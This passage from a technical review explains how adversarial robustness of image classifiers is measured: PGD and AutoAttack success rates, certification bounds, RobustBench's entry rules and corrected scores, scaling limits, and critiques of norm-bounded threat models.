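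Their measurements of confidence suggest a possible cause. On images the network got wrong under 100-step PGD, the module lowered the network's average confidence from 63.8% to 43.8%. When predictions are less confident, cross-entropy spreads its gradient over more wrong classes, which may make it harder to push any one of them above the correct class. A margin loss would not have this problem. With their version of the CW attack, the module's advantage was 4.1 points, much closer to AutoAttack's result.

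The module's formula also contains random draws. If these remain active at test time, Square Attack's poor result is weak evidence against gradient masking, and the white-box attacks should average gradients over several draws.

### Loss curves and steps to failure

Some researchers judge a model's robustness by the whole path of an attack. Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD from one random start for 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images per model. The models were three copies of a small convolutional network, one trained normally, one trained adversarially at ε = 0.1, and one trained adversarially at ε = 0.2.

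The study compared three measures: the average loss at each step, the alignment of successive gradients, and the step at which the label first became wrong. Durgule concludes that the loss and gradient alignment did not reliably indicate robustness, while the number of steps to failure clearly distinguished the models. The ordinary network typically failed after the first step. The network trained at ε = 0.1 failed at various steps, and many images kept their correct label throughout the attack on the network trained at ε = 0.2.

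The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, but they also had similar robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, the budget Durgule used to record the curves. The large difference in robustness appears only at ε = 0.2.

At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, where 1 means that the direction stays the same. The network trained at ε = 0.1 was less robust at the larger budget despite its higher gradient alignment, so high alignment is not a sign of a robust model.

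The evidence for steps to failure is weaker than it looks. The accuracies at ε = 0.1 suggest that about 85% of the correctly classified images survive all 20 steps on one adversarially trained network and about 89% on the other. This share is just the robust accuracy of a single run, measured on the initially correct images. The timing of the failures may still help with debugging. For example, if many images fail only in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably break more.

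### A checklist for failed attacks

1. Check the accuracy on unaltered images, then run the attack on an undefended version of the model. Accuracy should fall close to zero.
2. On ten images, confirm that the gradient exists and isn't zero, and that the loss is stable at nearby points.
3. Count the backward passes to make sure that the attack takes the steps it should.
4. Record every point, test it on the complete defence, and count the image as broken if any point within the budget fools the model.
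5. Compute D, double the number of steps, and try other step sizes and several restarts.
6. Repeat the attack with a second loss. Include a targeted attack.
7. Increase ε until accuracy reaches zero.
8. Run a gradient-free attack and look for images that only it can break.
9. Report the share of images that survive every attack, with the settings, the library and its version.

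## What PGD and APGD success rates say about robustness

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower bound, so the gap between them limits how much the attack can have missed. Huan Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network in a way that makes proofs easier. They certified 93.32% of the test images at ε = 0.3, and 93.96% survived AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's evaluation. The gap is 0.64 points, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 images. For the same group's CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, RobustBench lists a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack figure of 32.64%, a gap of 0.40 points.

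These networks give up much of their accuracy to make their robustness provable. The CIFAR-10 network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with over 93% for the most robust networks without a certificate.

### Why the gap stays open on large networks

The simplest robustness proofs start with the range of values each pixel can take. A program uses these to compute the range of every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the logits. If the correct class still has the highest logit in the worst case, the image is certified.

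This method can fail to certify a robust image because it treats units as independent. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel value by δ, between −1 and 1, and a network has two units, a = max(0, δ) and b = max(0, −δ). The correct class leads by 1.5 − a − b. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the method calculates a worst case of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and cannot certify the image. But a and b are never both positive, so the real minimum is 0.5 and the image is robust.

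If the lead is instead 1.5 − a − 2b, it equals −0.5 at δ = −1, so this image has an adversarial example. On both networks, PGD started at a positive δ moves to δ = 1 and stops there with a lead of 0.5. The attack and the proof fail in both cases, even though only the first image is robust.

Exact verification settles such cases. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), by Tjeng and colleagues, does this with a program that has a 0-or-1 variable for each unit that could be either active or at zero. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear and the worst case is easy to compute. The example has two cases to check, δ above zero and δ below it. A finished run either proves that an image is robust or produces an adversarial example, so it also shows exactly which images PGD missed. The number of cases can double with every undecided unit. A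 solver can rule out many of them at once, but exact verification is still infeasible for large networks.

For large adversarially trained networks, only the upper bound from attacks is very useful. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds from certification out of RobustBench because they often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind. The gap between the two bounds doesn't show how much of it comes from weak proofs and how much from weak attacks.

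Indirect evidence suggests that robust accuracy measured with these attacks is close to the true value for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 11 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench by 0.01 to 0.13 points in their developers' tests. On the leading CIFAR-100 network, a 2024 attack called MALT broke one more image, lowering robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. Several groups have tried and failed to find much stronger attacks. However, most of their attacks follow the same gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples, and repeated failure is weaker evidence than a certificate.

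### Scores that cannot rank models

A success rate near 100% shows that a model is vulnerable, but not how its vulnerability compares with that of other models. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench falls from 94.78% accuracy to 0.0% when attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many properties of image classifiers, reports that nearly all models without adversarial training scored below 10% against AutoAttack. It therefore used FGSM and PGD instead, which gave more varied scores.

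Using a weaker attack to spread out the models' success rates is a doubtful remedy, because the differences it produces partly reflect how well each model resists a poor search. The ViT-B/16 encoder described earlier looks fairly robust after 10 steps of PGD but not after 200. It would be better to keep the strong attack and reduce ε, or to run a minimum-norm attack and compare distances.

With a very large budget, the perturbation can turn a picture of a horse into something a person would call a dog. A model that then classifies the picture as a dog is correct, but the benchmark counts an error. This already happens to some extent at 8/255.

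Small differences can also come from the choice of test images. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With p = 50% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.58 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from 46.9% to 53.1%. With 10,000 images, it narrows to 49.0–51.0%.

The Swin-L network in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. Croce and colleagues list 59.56% for the same network on their own 5,000 images. The two figures are compatible, since the 95% confidence interval for the smaller sample is 59.3% to 65.3%. Without that interval, the 62.3% would seem to put the network well above every model on the leaderboard.

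Comparisons between two models are more precise if both are attacked on the same n images, because only the images on which their results differ matter. If model A alone resists the attack on b images and model B alone on c, the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy is roughly √(b + c)/n. With 1,000 images and a difference of 2 points, if b = 40 and c = 20, the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so A is probably better. If b = 200 and c = 180, the interval is about −1.8 to 5.8 points, so either model could be better. Papers rarely report b and c, although any evaluator who saves the result for each image can count them.

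None of this applies when two attacks run on the same model and images. If one breaks 12 more images than the other, robust accuracy on that test set is lower than the weaker attack's estimate. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. A half-point gain from a training method might disappear when the network is retrained.

### What RobustBench admits

Ranking models by attack results is fair only if the attack misses about the same number of adversarial examples on every model. If it misses adversarial examples for 0.1% of images on one model and 40% on another, the second model looks more robust because its adversarial examples are harder to find. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict the models they accept in three ways.

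- Gradients with respect to the image must in general not be zero. This excludes models that round their inputs, for example.
- The model must be deterministic. Otherwise the label can change between runs, and even the definition of robust accuracy becomes unclear.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, since backpropagating through one is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break RobustBench's entry rules usually make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works for all of them. Most diffusion purifiers are excluded because they are random, so the top model on the leaderboard ranks first only among the kinds of model the benchmark can test. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every submission and publish a lower robust accuracy if anyone finds a stronger attack.

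MeanSparse shows why this second column matters. It modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their averages. The modified networks scored higher than the originals under AutoAttack, but both versions of APGD, adapted with BPDA, then gave lower figures on the CIFAR networks. The table combines RobustBench's figures with the AutoAttack score that Bunzel lists for ImageNet.

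| Network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In every row, an apparent gain turns into a loss. Bunzel's 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is the uncorrected score.

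AutoAttack overestimated robustness by a larger margin for a model that adds a neural differential equation to an existing network. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the original network. When the evaluators also tried images that APGD had made for the original network, the model's accuracy fell to 64.20%. The leaderboard's automatic warning flags this model as potentially unreliable, but it doesn't flag MeanSparse. The restrictions and the warning catch many problems, but adaptive attacks are still needed to find the rest.

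Even comparable scores don't isolate the effect of a training method, because the networks differ in size, architecture and training data. A few older ones were tested with a slightly smaller perturbation limit, 0.031 instead of 8/255.

### The leading scores in 2026

In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first for CIFAR-10 with 73.71%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best figure in Croce and colleagues' tables was 59.68%, for a Swin-L network trained with the MIMIR method. Bunzel noted in July that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard is no longer a complete record of the field.

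Two published results are higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 95.76% on unaltered images. Vision transformers had done poorly on such small images, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They added synthetic training images from a diffusion model and trained for much longer. A smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the training data, and the larger one reached its record 74.97% after 10,000.

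On ImageNet, the best reported result exceeds the leaderboard by a wider margin. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report 71.0% robust accuracy on 5,000 validation images, more than 11 points above the leaderboard. Their transformer has about a billion weights, five times as many as the largest earlier models, and they trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they first trained with a single PGD step on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, then briefly with three steps on full-size images.

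Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unmodified images, which an attack's success rate doesn't measure. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the loss under attack with

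$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E' .$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. B′ and E′ depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E′ remains. Even with unlimited perfect images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy.

Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. The paper's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. More efficient training can help slightly, and the paper reports matching the previous record with 20% less computation, but the curve makes it infeasible to reach that level by adding computation alone.

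The 90% figure is a long extrapolation from networks that scored below 75%, and it applies to one family of architectures and one training recipe. The transformers of Wu and colleagues could scale differently. On ImageNet, scaling has since produced large gains, though from a lower starting point.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites the inefficiency that Bartoldson and colleagues found and turns instead to models that use more computation to reason for longer before they answer. In the earlier experiments it discusses, attacks on OpenAI's o1-v still succeeded 39% of the time at the largest amount of reasoning shown.

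### Images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues' small human study, described earlier, also suggests that robust accuracy has a ceiling near 90%. In one example, AutoAttack altered an image of a horse until people disagreed with its label. The best networks are about 25 points below 100%, but only about 15 points below human accuracy by this estimate.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes the result of an attack that had reportedly reduced a model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to near zero. The attack had used perturbations much larger than the 8/255 limit. When the limit was enforced, the model kept more than 20% accuracy in a preliminary test. Some of the images within the limit, such as a house altered to look like a road, also fooled a lecture audience, who picked the attack's target class from a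 short list. This was not a controlled experiment, but the result agrees with the earlier study.

Both cases involve robust models, which probably matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work in which images made to fool a robust network misled people more often than images made to fool an ordinary one. As models become more robust, an attack has to change what the picture appears to show, so invalid images should make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

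Robustness doesn't imply that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which a pair of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used in these pairs agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design forces these rates to average exactly 50%, because one network in each pair must agree with the person and the other must not. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

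*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) started from random noise instead of test images and followed the gradient, with no perturbation budget, until a network was over 90% confident in a chosen class. Many of the resulting images still looked like noise to people. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these images varied in fewer independent directions, but even the most robust networks confidently classified vast numbers of meaningless images. The correlation may partly come from the method, because a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its images stay as varied as the noise they started from. Either way, robust accuracy describes a network's behaviour only in small neighbourhoods of ordinary photographs, so it does not cover images like these.

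### The dispute over norm-bounded tests

Critics object to the standard budgets for different reasons. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), by Lorenz and colleagues, calls AutoAttack at 8/255 unrealistically strong. It reports that even simple detectors recognise nearly all the altered images, which would prevent most attacks in practice, and that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. Human observers in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also identified more than 80% of altered images at 8/255, but did poorly when the perturbations were small.

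The detection result is less decisive than it looks, because AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, and an attacker who knew about one would. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on *The Odds Are Odd*, described earlier, got past a detector at this same budget. High resolution doesn't protect an undefended model either. According to Croce and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet has 0.00% robust accuracy at only half the CIFAR-10 budget. The human result matters much less in a system that processes images automatically than in one where a person checks them.

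Other critics find the threat model too narrow, and the evidence supports them. A CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 49.25% on RobustBench, but such a network had only 8.0% against the ℓ1 version of APGD at ε = 12. Talluri reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten models. This figure should be treated with some caution because the accompanying list of models attributes at least one leaderboard score to the wrong paper.

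Adversarial training can lower or raise a network's accuracy on images with ordinary damage. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. The undefended network had 74.4% accuracy, and three adversarially trained ones had 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Averaged over many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, one ℓ∞-trained network had 82.82% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for the undefended one. Success rates under PGD or APGD would not have predicted either this gain or the drop in fog.

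Robustness carries over to some attacks not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-weight model only against ℓ∞ perturbations, yet it beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1. The large number of training images may account for part of this improvement.

A white-box test also assumes more knowledge than many attackers have. In Tao and colleagues' transfer experiment, PGD nearly always fooled the network it was run on, but the same images seldom fooled other networks, and adding momentum only partly closed the gap. White-box results therefore overstate the immediate danger from an attacker who must guess at the model, though less so when the attacker has better methods.

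Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small perturbations is "necessary but not sufficient". They argue for measuring it because the set of allowed images is exactly defined and anyone can repeat the test. Fog, cropping and physical stickers are closer to what cameras and attackers produce, but it is much harder to define every allowed version of them and search for the worst. Croce and colleagues also point to uses outside security, since robust networks often transfer better to new tasks and have gradients that people find easier to interpret. A company worried about a particular attacker therefore has reason to run the standard test first, then a second one built around what that attacker can do.
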